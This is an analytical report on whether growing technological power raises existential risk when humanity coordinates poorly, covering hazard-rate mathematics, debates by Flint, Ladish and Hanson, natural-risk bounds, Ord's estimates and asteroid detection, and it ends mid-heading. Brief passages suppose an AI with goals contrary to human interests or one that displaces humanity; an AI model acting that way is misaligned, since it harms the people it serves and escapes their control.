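# Whether technological power raises or lowers existential risk when humanity coordinates poorly

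## The question and the quantities it turns on

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some of this risk comes from natural events, such as asteroid impacts, and some from human action. Writers disagree about whether growing technological power raises or lowers the total risk. Some argue that most inventions give more power to a humanity that cannot act together, which makes a self-inflicted catastrophe more likely. Others argue that technology also removes threats and may bring humanity out of a dangerous period sooner.

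Asteroid defence and intercontinental nuclear war illustrate both views, because each needs a long-range rocket and a nuclear explosive. The rocket came from the weapons programme. In May 1954 the Soviet government ordered Sergey Korolev's design bureau to develop the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile. Six days later, according to Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, Korolev sent the government a report on artificial satellites and pointed out that the new missile would make one possible. His engineers called their first satellite design Object D because it was the fifth type of payload for the R-7, after four types of nuclear warhead container. The American Atlas rocket family also began as a weapon. According to Lockheed Martin, it started in 1957 as the first successful American intercontinental missile. *Defending Planet Earth* (2010),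 a US National Research Council study of how to stop an asteroid, used a launch on an Atlas V for its sample flights.

Nuclear explosives have the same double use. The council found that they were the only practical means then available of changing the orbit of an asteroid more than about a kilometre across, short of crashing 100 or more massive spacecraft into it. The favoured method is to set off the device above the surface, where its radiation heats a thin layer of rock that flies off and pushes the rest of the asteroid the other way. In the council's simulations, a burst about 150 metres above a one-kilometre body changed its speed by a little over two centimetres per second and left about 97.5 per cent of it in one piece. Over a decade or more, that change shifts the asteroid by thousands of kilometres. Weapons and rocket institutes still work on the idea. *Nuking An Asteroid on Short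 Notice Could Save Us* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports on two scenarios from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology. *Asteroid defense hits a lump in the road* (Rummler, 2026) describes new simulations at Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, which suggest that where the X-rays land matters a great deal on a lumpy asteroid.

In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Sagan and Ostro also warned that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can, with more effort, push a harmless one onto one. They thought misuse was probably a greater danger than the impacts themselves, and advised against building a deflection system until astronomers found an object heading for Earth. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, later responded to that fear in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. Whoever is right, the same knowledge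 has made one kind of catastrophe easier to prevent and another possible. Weighing these two effects requires defined terms.

### Kinds of risk, and what coordination means

A catastrophe is existential only if humanity could never recover from it. Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people. Even that would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

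*Natural risk* is existential risk from events people do not cause, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. *Anthropogenic risk* is existential risk from human action, including accidents and unintended side effects as well as weapons.

*Coordination* is the ability of states, firms and individuals to agree on a course that serves them all and to keep to it. Fishing crews on a shared lake coordinate when they agree on a catch limit and none of them secretly exceeds it. Keeping to the course matters as much as agreeing on it, so an agreement that everyone signs but half the parties break is poor coordination.

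Alex Flint uses the phrase *dis-coordinated humanity* to describe the present condition, in which humanity has great power but little ability to use it reliably together. In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, he compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the capacity to remake the physical world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more specific term, the *semi-anarchic default condition*, for a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance and widely varied motives, including those of a few people who want to cause destruction. Unlike Flint's phrase, which describes how humanity uses its power, Bostrom's term describes the conditions that would make misuse hard to stop.

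Even people who all want the same thing can fail to get it if it is a *global public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Each party is then tempted to pay too little. The search for dangerous asteroids is an example. Sagan and Ostro described a plan for six telescopes around the world that would find more than 95 per cent of the threatening objects at least a kilometre across within 30 years, for a total of $300 million. That is a small sum for governments, but each still has a reason to let others pay, because the search would make every country safer, including those that contributed nothing.

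### Risk in a year and risk over time

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe occurs, given that none has yet. *Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over time. For example, a driver who faces a tiny risk each day faces a much larger one over a working life.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the link between the two. Write δ for the hazard rate and S for the probability that humanity has survived so far. In each short interval S shrinks by the fraction δ, so that dS/dt = −δS, and S starts at 1. The solution is

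S = exp(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt is cumulative risk.

At a steady hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, X is 0.1 and S is about 90 per cent after a century. After a thousand years, X is 1 and S is about 37 per cent.

Cumulative risk is therefore not a probability, and it can exceed 1. The larger it is, the lower the chance of surviving. Even at a constant rate of 0.1 per cent a year, X would grow without limit and S would fall towards zero. If the hazard rate instead halved every century, the centuries would contribute 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, for a total of 0.2, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 82 per cent.

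A falling hazard rate does not allow lasting survival if it falls too slowly. A rate of 1/(1000 + t), with t in years, also starts at 0.1 per cent and falls towards zero, yet the chance of survival is 50 per cent after 1,000 years and 10 per cent after 9,000, and it approaches zero in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that lasting survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite.

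Anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high now and still hopes for a long future must therefore believe in something like a *time of perils*, a temporary period of high hazard before the rate falls to a lasting low level. This hypothesis is often linked with Sagan. In slides on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) remark that its proponents have defended it "surprisingly little, for its importance".

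How a danger builds up over time depends on its kind. *State risk* continues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. *Transition risk* arises once, during the development of a new technology, and ends when that step is complete. The slides give a world that knows how to make nuclear weapons or viruses as an example of state risk, and the work of a laboratory at the frontier of virology as an example of transition risk. One line of research can carry both, since a pathogen may escape during the experiment that creates it, and the published method may remain usable for decades after the experiment has ended safely. State risk accumulates the longer the world stays at that level of technology. Transition risk depends on how many steps people take and how carefully they take each one, and delay by itself may not change it.

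### Why danger from human action is a product

Anthropogenic risk requires both the power to do irreparable harm and a failure to stop people from using it. The risk is better modelled as the product of these two factors than as their sum, because it is close to zero when either factor is. A band of hunters 20,000 years ago may have coordinated badly with its neighbours, but no quarrel between them could have ended humanity. A world with large arsenals and near-perfect coordination would have that power but would almost never misuse it.

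The following formula is an illustration made for this reference, and no published estimate rests on it:

yearly risk = n(1 − m) + d(1 − c)

- n is natural risk per year, before any technological protection.
- m is the share of natural risk that technology prevents.
- d is what anthropogenic risk per year would be with no coordination at all.
- c is the share of that risk which coordination prevents.

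The second term, d(1 − c), is the product of power and poor coordination, and it excludes natural risk. Without telescopes or rockets, humanity would be exposed to every asteroid even if it agreed perfectly or had no weapons. People who emphasize the risk that technology removes are referring to m, while those who emphasize power in uncoordinated hands are referring to d and to how far c is from 1.

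Whether a new technology raises or lowers total risk can depend on c, as the following example shows. Let natural risk, n, be one in a million a year, a little under the upper bound of one in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote from earlier research. The other values are invented. At the outset there is no protection and no dangerous technology, so total yearly risk is also one in a million. A new technology then prevents 90 per cent of natural risk but creates an anthropogenic risk that would be 100 in a million a year with no coordination. If coordination prevents 90 per cent of that anthropogenic risk, total yearly risk rises to 0.1 + 10 = 10.1 in a million, about ten times the original level. If coordination prevents 99.9 per cent, the same technology lowers the total to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the original level. Total risk stays the same if coordination prevents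 99.1 per cent.

More generally, a technology that does not change coordination lowers yearly risk when n times the rise in m is greater than (1 − c) times the rise in d. The left side cannot exceed the existing natural risk, while the right side has no such low limit. This favours the pessimists wherever natural risk is small and coordination is mediocre.

It does not settle the matter for them, because technology need not raise d. Vaccines and quick detection of new diseases protect against engineered plagues as well as natural ones, so they lower d. Some knowledge may also improve c. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, may have made nuclear war less likely. When d is already large, a small improvement of either kind can reduce existential risk more than removing every asteroid would.

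The formula makes three important simplifications. It treats coordination as a single number, though states may manage one danger well and another badly. It treats m and c as separate, though in practice they overlap. The National Research Council stressed that the decision to act against an asteroid is political rather than technical, so a divided humanity might have the rockets but fail to launch them in time. The formula also describes only a single year, so it cannot by itself show the effect of a change of pace.

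### Three questions that sound alike

The question "Does technology raise existential risk?" can mean at least three things, and people often present an answer to one as an answer to another.

Whether past technology raised risk depends on how yearly risk today compares with yearly risk at some earlier date. Flint's argument starts from the claim that existential risk is much greater now than a few millennia ago because humans have gained power. In the formula, this means that d(1 − c) has grown by more than any reduction technology has made in n.

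History is some guide to whether the next technology will raise existential risk, but that technology may be a better vaccine or an easier way to build a pathogen, and these push d in opposite directions. The effect also depends on who will have the invention and what they can agree to do with it, which the average of past inventions does not show.

Cumulative risk is the relevant quantity for judging whether faster overall progress would raise existential risk. Faster progress may raise the hazard rate for the coming decades and still lower cumulative risk, if it shortens the time spent at a dangerous level of technology. In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. One can consistently hold that past technology raised risk and that faster progress would now lower it.

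Speeding up or slowing down all technology at once is also different from *differential technological development*, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. A government can want vaccines sooner and pathogen engineering later without taking a position on the pace of science as a whole.

This report first covers the historical question, with Flint's argument and then a count of the natural risks that technology can remove. It then covers the next technology, including how inventions become dangerous under poor coordination and how well humanity actually coordinates. The remaining topics are the overall pace of technology, the order of inventions, and engineered pandemics as a numerical example.

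## Testing the argument that more power in uncoordinated hands raises risk

Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) tries to justify concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible. Flint takes no position on whether AI systems will have goals, how fast they will improve or how many there will be. His case depends mostly on the claim that existential risk tends to rise when humanity gains power quickly. That claim applies to any powerful technology, so a reader can test it without first settling anything about AI.

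### Flint's argument

Flint calls a system powerful if a small change to its design could have a disproportionately large effect on the future of life. His examples are finance, justice, government and international cooperation. All of them need people to run, as a court needs judges, lawyers and clerks to deliver a summons. Flint thinks AI may produce the first powerful systems that run without people inside them. Engineers can improve aircraft and cookware by trial and error, but they have not been able to improve human minds that way. Once a powerful system no longer depends on human minds, its makers can improve every part of it, and its power can grow over years or decades.

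His reasoning about risk then has four steps:

1. Humans have gained a great deal of power over the past few millennia.
2. As a result, existential risk is much higher today than it was then.
3. Another quick gain in power should, by default, raise existential risk again.
4. AI is the development most likely to bring such a gain.

Flint deliberately leaves AI out of the evidence that risk has risen, because he would be assuming the danger he wants to establish if he counted it. He also does not need to assume that machines will take control. Whether people hold their new power for minutes, decades or forever, there is a period in which they gain it quickly.

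The words "by default" matter because Flint accepts that some gains in power lower existential risk, and says this has happened at some times and places. In his comparison with a teenager who suddenly receives vast power, the gift could also go well if it came slowly enough to keep pace with the teenager's growing wisdom, or if it came with a wise genie that knew the teenager's interests and would act only on them. Flint is therefore concerned about power that grows faster than the wisdom to use it.

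Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, summarised the post in his Alignment Newsletter. He thought one could quibble with some of the steps, but this sort of argument "basically works". He added that the argument shows only that AI risk is worth looking into, and that justifying particular measures against it requires much more detailed arguments.

### The exchange in the comments

A commenter on the post objected that most technologies reduce existential risk because they give people more ways to deal with the consequences of something like a meteor impact.

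Flint agreed that this was a benefit but asked the commenter to consider how the same technologies might also increase risk. He wrote that most of them add to human power, and he thought it very dangerous for people who coordinate poorly to gain more of it, though people who coordinated well could do so safely. He also argued that existential risk rises when a dis-coordinated humanity develops biological weapons, and that it has already risen when that humanity develops whatever makes those weapons possible. The same reasoning can be applied to earlier and earlier inventions.

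The commenter found this circular. Flint was using history to show that rapid technological change is dangerous, but on his account the historical changes were dangerous only because they led toward biological weapons or AI that might cause a future catastrophe. The commenter thought that past progress had not created existential risk at the time, and that Flint would have to argue instead that current progress could lead to a qualitatively different level of power.

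Flint replied that every existential risk concerns a possible future event, since no existential catastrophe has happened. Biological weapons have never caused one, yet people still conclude that they carry some existential risk. He proposed judging each period by how close humanity came to danger and how poorly it coordinated at the time.

The commenter answered that humanity had no experience of existential risk from growing power until 1945, or a few years earlier for people who knew of the atomic bomb project. Before then, nobody thought technology posed such a risk, and it didn't. In the commenter's view, someone could dispute this only by taking the strange position that Michael Faraday, the 19th-century physicist who discovered how to generate electricity from magnetism, increased existential risk because his work would contribute to dangerous AI hundreds of years later.

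Flint then asked how the commenter would assess existential risk at a past date, and whether that meant asking what people believed at the time. The commenter offered no method, but agreed that Faraday's work may have contributed to existential risk. The commenter denied that this was evidence for Flint's conclusion, arguing that only people who already thought AI was dangerous would count the work as a contribution, so it could not persuade anyone else.

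### How far the charge of circularity holds

The commenter's charge is too strong as stated. Faraday's discovery also helped make nuclear weapons possible, since the plants that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs needed enormous amounts of electricity. Someone with no opinion about AI can therefore believe that Faraday contributed to existential risk.

But Faraday's work does not become new evidence when nuclear weapons replace AI as the danger it led to. His work looks dangerous only to someone who already thinks nuclear weapons are dangerous. The bomb also depended on chemistry, metalworking and mathematics, and nobody could have built it if any of these had been missing. Treating each as a separate case in which greater power raised existential risk would count the same case dozens of times.

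The precursor argument also applies to technologies that reduce risk. Faraday's work led to generators, which power the refrigerators that keep vaccines cold and the observatories that look for asteroids. If his work is partly responsible for the danger of later weapons, it must also be partly responsible for the protection that later medicine and astronomy provide. Tracing consequences back to him does not show whether the danger or the protection is larger.

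Flint and the commenter were also discussing different quantities. The commenter was thinking of the hazard rate, meaning the risk at the time, while Flint's precursor argument concerns the risk that came later. Faraday's discovery did not change the hazard rate in 1831, because nobody could then have used it to end humanity, but it may have increased cumulative risk over the following centuries. Flint's historical claim, however, compares existential risk today with that of a few millennia ago, which is a comparison of hazard rates. Precursors cannot support that claim unless they made the world more dangerous at the time.

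### Judging the risk at a past date

People's beliefs about extinction are a poor measure of the risk they faced. According to Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, the idea that the human species might die out did not exist until a few centuries ago. Ancient myths of the end of the world did not include a physical universe that carries on without people. Even so, an asteroid could have killed everyone before the idea existed.

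The commenter was also wrong that nobody before the 1940s connected technology with the end of humanity. In a letter of April 1862, reproduced by Today in Science History, the American writer Henry Adams predicted that science would become the master of men, and thought the human race might some day commit suicide "by blowing up the world". H. G. Wells imagined "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Big Think says they burn continuously and destroy whole cities, in a war that eventually leads to a harmonious world state. In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", quoted in *the 100 year extinction panic is back* (2024), Winston Churchill wrote that mankind had not become noticeably more virtuous or better guided, yet now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination".

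Churchill's sentence is close to Flint's argument, with virtue and guidance in place of coordination. It was also premature, because no weapon in 1924 could have exterminated humanity. Yet *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that almost no one linked the far more powerful bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki with human extinction, despite the apocalyptic language of the time.

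A better way to answer Flint's question is to ask what people could have done with the tools of the period, how likely they were to do it, and what nature might have done to them. The answer does not depend on whether anyone at the time had thought of these dangers. By this standard, the commenter is right about Faraday's lifetime, even though people then did imagine technological doom.

The argument also implies that existential risk began to rise steeply in 1945 rather than jumping all at once. The United States had only a handful of atomic bombs that year and could not have ended humanity with them. Within two decades, the United States and the Soviet Union had built large arsenals that included hydrogen bombs, some hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

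### One trend, or one recent rise

Flint describes ten thousand years of existential risk plotted against human power as a line that goes "very much up-and-to-the-right". The claim that risk is higher at the end of the line than at the beginning is easy to defend. The previous section quoted an upper bound on natural risk of one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. Anyone who thinks nuclear war and engineered pathogens together pose a greater existential risk than that must agree that the total has risen. Many people who consider extinction by nuclear war very unlikely would still put its probability this century above one in 8,700.

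A sceptic could refuse to put a figure on the risk. The essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* argues that we cannot know the answer to a question that depends on forecasts beyond the next decade and on several assumptions all being true. It suggests that an expert's judgement of a coming apocalypse may then deserve no more weight than an eight-year-old's. Such scepticism would equally weaken Flint's claim that risk has risen and the commenter's claim that most technologies reduce it.

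The shape of the line counts against Flint more than its endpoints do. Farming, writing, gunpowder, the steam engine and electricity all greatly increased human power, but none gave anyone the means to end humanity at the time. If quick gains in power generally raise existential risk, we should see it in these cases, and we do not. For about 99 per cent of the ten thousand years, human-caused existential risk stayed close to zero while power grew.

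This history fits a threshold better than a steady trend. Quarrelling groups can ruin each other with less destructive power, but they can ruin everyone only above a certain level. *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), similarly states that the risks of emerging technologies were often small compared with their benefits in the past, but no longer are because governance struggles to keep up with the pace of change.

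A threshold leaves very few cases to test the argument against. With AI excluded, nuclear weapons and the engineering of pathogens are the clearest examples of new powers that might end humanity. Both arose in the past hundred years in the same world of rival states, so they are not fully independent. The same period also brought antibiotics, mass vaccination and satellites, which added to human power without any comparable danger. A forecaster who knew only these cases would have reason to examine the next powerful technology closely, but could not say that it would probably raise the total risk.

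The long trend is also weak evidence about speed. Flint's conclusion is about quick gains, but gains were slow for most of the ten thousand years he covers. To show that speed itself is dangerous, he would have to compare fast and slow gains of similar size, and he does not.

### Survival as evidence

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and some people take this as a sign that the danger is small. Flint objects, in his reply to the commenter, that nobody would be here to discuss an existential catastrophe if one had happened. This is true only of extinction, because survivors of a permanent collapse could look back on it. The absence of such a collapse is therefore ordinary evidence about the danger.

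How far humanity's survival since 1945 should lower estimates of extinction risk depends on how one treats the fact that only survivors can make those estimates. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the annual chance of extinction since 1945 is equally likely to have been 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The chance of surviving 81 years is about 44 per cent at the higher rate and 99 per cent at the lower. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 per cent to about 31 per cent. It stays at 50 per cent if one holds instead that any observer was bound to find humanity alive.

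Even the treatment more favourable to optimists therefore leaves a substantial chance that the rate was a hundred times higher than they think. Eight decades is too short a period to distinguish the two rates well, so the record of survival neither refutes nor supports Flint's view of the present. False alarms and laboratory accidents are more useful evidence, because people survive them and can study how close they came to disaster.

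### Whether power is a single quantity

Flint's graph puts human power on a single axis, but hydrogen bombs, vaccines and telescopes give people different abilities, and a country can have a lot of one ability and little of another. Telescopes mainly protect against natural risk, bombs add to anthropogenic risk, and vaccines can reduce both.

Flint calls a system powerful if small changes to it have large effects on the future, whether good or bad. As a system becomes more powerful, how people design and use it matters more, but it does not follow that the average result is worse. Flint also counts government and international cooperation as powerful systems. Making these more effective increases both human power and coordination, so existential risk may well fall.

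Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse. The July 2023 essay *the technology bucket error*, about attitudes to technology in the AI safety debate, describes people who think interfering with technological progress is bad because so many past technologies turned out well. But the success of refrigerators is little evidence about the safety of a new pathogen.

Existential risk also depends on how exposed people are to a danger, and people can change their exposure without gaining destructive power. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) distinguish vulnerabilities by their origin. Some come from human nature or from humanity's location in space and time. Others exist because people have failed to act, have acted inadequately or have created the weakness on purpose. Flint's dis-coordinated humanity suffers mainly from failures to act. A technology that made these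 failures less harmful, such as a food supply that could survive a nuclear winter, would reduce existential risk even if states remained just as divided.

### What the premises support

The weak claim is that growing power has made it possible for humanity to destroy itself. The first two steps of Flint's argument support this well, because one or two examples are enough to show that something is possible. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens serve as examples because of what they can do, so the claim doesn't depend on a long historical trend. Flint's evidence also supports the further claim that total existential risk is higher now than it was a few millennia ago.

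Flint's premises do not support the strong claim that each further gain in power raises net risk, and he rejects that claim himself when he grants that some gains lower risk. His third step makes a weaker claim, that a quick gain will raise risk unless there is some special reason to think otherwise. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to investigate, and it matches Shah's reading. Using it to forecast the net effect requires an estimate of how much protection the new technology brings and how much harm coordination will prevent. There have been too few cases since 1945 to replace those estimates.

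The commenter's opening claim has the same weakness. Even if most technologies help people cope with disasters, it does not follow that most reduce total risk, because one new weapon may outweigh many useful inventions.

By the end, Flint and the commenter were closer than their tone suggests. Flint wrote of the danger of giving humanity more power than it has now. The commenter thought it plausible that progress today is producing levels of power that pose existential risks, and asked for an argument that these levels differ in kind from those of the past. Both statements are consistent with a threshold above which more power becomes an existential danger. If Flint argued explicitly for a threshold, he could drop the ten-thousand-year trend, and Faraday with it. He would then have to explain, for each new technology, why an uncoordinated humanity could not contain it.

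### Ladish's stronger thesis

In *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, Jeffrey Ladish claims that extinction is certain unless humanity coordinates, whereas Flint describes a default that may have exceptions. Ladish borrows Bostrom's metaphor of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that people will eventually draw a black ball if they keep developing new technologies without coordination.

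His historical evidence is about motives. American physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build it first, and fear of a rival also led to the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union justified producing large quantities of anthrax, plague and smallpox in the same way, although the United States, as far as Ladish knows, had no comparably large programme. Inventors also seek profit and prestige, while people who prevent dangerous inventions rarely become famous. This evidence makes it believable that an uncoordinated humanity would build a black ball if it could, but it does not show that a black ball exists.

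The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point in a Facebook exchange that Ladish attached to his essay. Hanson thought "will" was far too strong a word. Ladish answered that he was mainly assuming continued progress in fields such as computing and biotechnology. Hanson replied that Ladish was assuming much more than that. Ladish then stated the extra premise that if technology improves, humans will discover some self-sustaining process that causes their extinction. His candidates were an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself), an engineered organism that spreads out of control, and vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space).

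Hanson said this assumption does not fit experience with technology so far. Ladish agreed, but thought it fit the history of evolution, where new kinds of organism have replaced older ones. Hanson objected that species do not tend to destroy themselves through a single improvement. The comparison suits some of Ladish's candidates better than others. A new organism or an AI system might displace humanity as a competitor would, but vacuum decay and nuclear war have no parallel in evolution.

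As the previous section explained, extinction is certain in the long run only if cumulative risk grows without limit. Ladish must therefore also rule out the possibility that, while humanity is still uncoordinated, protective technology or an end to dangerous research lowers the hazard rate fast enough to keep cumulative risk bounded. If either could happen, people might get through a dangerous period by luck and then be safe, so extinction would not be certain, whether or not it was likely.

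His thesis also implies little about the near future, so someone could accept it and still disagree with him about whether the next few inventions are dangerous. Ladish told Hanson that he could imagine technology staying below the level of a black ball for the next 100 to 500 years, but would be quite surprised if it did so for 1,000 to 100,000 years. These periods allow very different rates. If the yearly chance of reaching such a technology were constant, a 95 per cent chance of reaching it within 100,000 years would require only about 0.003 per cent a year, or about 1.5 per cent over the next 500 years. The same 95 per cent within 1,000 years would require 0.3 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over the next century.

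The thesis also does not imply that coordination would make humanity safe. Ladish calls international coordination necessary but not sufficient, because people cannot always tell in advance which research is dangerous. He writes that even if every country shared its intelligence and enforced common laws, someone might still draw a black ball by accident.

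## Counting the natural risks that technology can remove

The commenter who disputed Flint's argument gave meteor impacts as an example of the dangers that technology helps people survive. The size of that benefit depends on how likely nature was to end humanity without technology. If the chance was high, the protection from telescopes, rockets and vaccines is a large benefit to weigh against the danger of new weapons.

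### What two million years of survival imply

Nobody can measure the rate of human extinction directly, because humans have not gone extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead estimates a limit on the natural rate from how long humans have survived. This method accounts for undiscovered hazards, which a sum of the probabilities of known natural hazards would leave out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote the paper's limit of one in 870,000 a year.

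The method assumes that the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, so the survival formula from the first section becomes e^(−μt), where μ is the yearly rate and t is the number of years. A higher rate makes long survival less likely, so some rates are too high to believe given how long humans have survived. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have lasted roughly 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, a species would have about two chances in a billion of lasting that long.

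The looser of two tests rejects any annual extinction rate μ that would have given humanity less than a one in ten chance of surviving as long as it has. Setting e^(−μt) equal to 0.1 gives an upper limit of μ = 2.3/t, which for 200,000 years is about one in 87,000 a year. The stricter test uses one in a million instead of one in ten, which raises the limit to about one in 14,000. The figure of one in 870,000 comes from applying the looser test to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

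That figure is therefore less certain than its frequent use suggests. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues claim near certainty only for one in 14,000. The longer record also covers a whole genus, which survives as long as any of its species does. Several human species died out during those two million years, some probably because of competition from our ancestors. Even so, the lifespans of those species fit the limit fairly well. The median for humans and their extinct relatives is about 970,000 years, corrected for gaps in the fossil record.

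The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Modern conditions can make a natural event worse, for example when air travel spreads a new disease or a government mistakes an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack. The limit also covers only extinction. Civilisation did not exist for most of the record, so the record cannot show how often a natural disaster would cause its permanent collapse.

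### The survivorship objection

Any observer was bound to find humanity alive, which casts doubt on this longer record as evidence of low risk, just as it does on humanity's survival since 1945. If science takes about 200,000 years to develop, any scientists will look back on 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the world was. There is a fuller reply in this case, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how a species might acquire the ability to study its past.

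In the simplest model, a species gains the ability to do science through a chance event that is equally likely in any year. Suppose natural disasters usually destroyed a species within 1,000 years, while science took a million years on average to appear. Nearly all of the few species that developed science before dying would have done so early, so they would look back on only about 1,000 years of history. Humans look back on far more, which counts against such a high extinction rate. However slowly the researchers assumed science appears, their limits on the extinction rate rose by less than a factor of two.

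The bias is serious only if science cannot arrive early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, we could learn nothing about the extinction rate in that period from humanity's survival. The researchers find such a fixed timescale implausible because human development was so uneven. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, whereas modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the early toolmakers did not develop science any sooner.

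Better evidence comes from events whose occurrence depends little on whether humans exist to study them. The fossil record of the past 541 million years contains 18 mass extinctions, or about one every 30 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about every six million years, and the vast lava floods linked with some mass extinctions occur about every 32 million years. These intervals give no reason to think that humanity's survival so far was unlikely.

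Explosive eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur every 17,000 years on average, according to one recent estimate. If that is right, humans have lived through about a dozen of them. The largest eruption of the past two million years occurred 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

### Ord's estimates

We cannot infer the size of human-caused risk from a limit on natural risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of the main dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The totals in this selection include some smaller or less specific dangers.

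| Natural danger | Ord's estimate | Human-caused danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| | | AI with goals contrary to human interests | 1 in 10 |
| Total natural | 1 in 10,000 | Total human-caused | 1 in 6 |

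These numbers are Ord's own judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are not completely objective or precise, and that he meant only to convey the right order of magnitude. The natural estimates, which rest on craters, eruptions and fossils, are better supported than those for AI and engineered pandemics, since these technologies have hardly any track record.

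Ord's total for human-caused risk is more than 1,600 times his total for natural risk, so moderate errors would not close the gap. Even if the human-caused total were a hundred times too high, it would still be about 17 times the natural total.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes how the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI have changed since he finished the book, giving the direction of change instead of a new table of estimates. He thinks climate risk fell, because emissions are heading below the worst projections and scientists have narrowed the range of likely warming. Nuclear risk rose with the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI, he describes changes in both directions. None of these changes affects his estimates of natural risk.

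In that column, asteroids and comets, the commenter's example, account for only about one hundredth of the total natural risk, and supervolcanoes for nearly all the rest. The asteroid figure is low partly because astronomers had already spent decades looking for asteroids.

### Finding asteroids

In 1994, astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids whose orbits cross Earth's, and Sagan and Ostro put the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. According to Ord in *The Precipice*, astronomers had since found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, and almost certainly all the larger ones. None of those found was due to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Ord therefore put the chance of an impact by a 1–10 kilometre asteroid at one in 120,000 for the next century, compared with one in 6,000 for an average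 century.

This twentyfold reduction came without moving any asteroids. In his later essay, Ord distinguishes lowering a risk from discovering that it was lower than feared, and asteroid surveys have so far done the second. They would prevent a catastrophe only by finding an object on a collision course early enough for someone to act. That possibility makes them valuable insurance, but they have not yet prevented an impact.

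Smaller objects are less well known. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* reports that astronomers have found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across, each of which could devastate a region. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for the rest. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off instead of the sunlight they reflect, so it can find dark ones, and it will search closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. NASA (2026) reported in October that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready. Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, followed by at least five years of observation.

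The warning system's most serious test so far was 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. Soon after astronomers discovered it in December 2024, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose to 3.1 per cent. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026) calls it the most dangerous space rock discovered up to then. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), it prompted the International Asteroid Warning Network's first threat communication. Astronomers ruled out an Earth impact in February 2025.

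We should expect the estimated probability of impact to rise and then suddenly fall even for an asteroid that is going to miss. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths. As more observations narrow that range, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, so the probability rises. Once the range no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops to almost zero.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon until astronomers ruled that out too, using two observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* predicts that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. A direct hit on the Earth would have destroyed a city but not civilisation, so the episode tested asteroid detection and warning but did not show how governments would handle an existential threat.

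### Moving one

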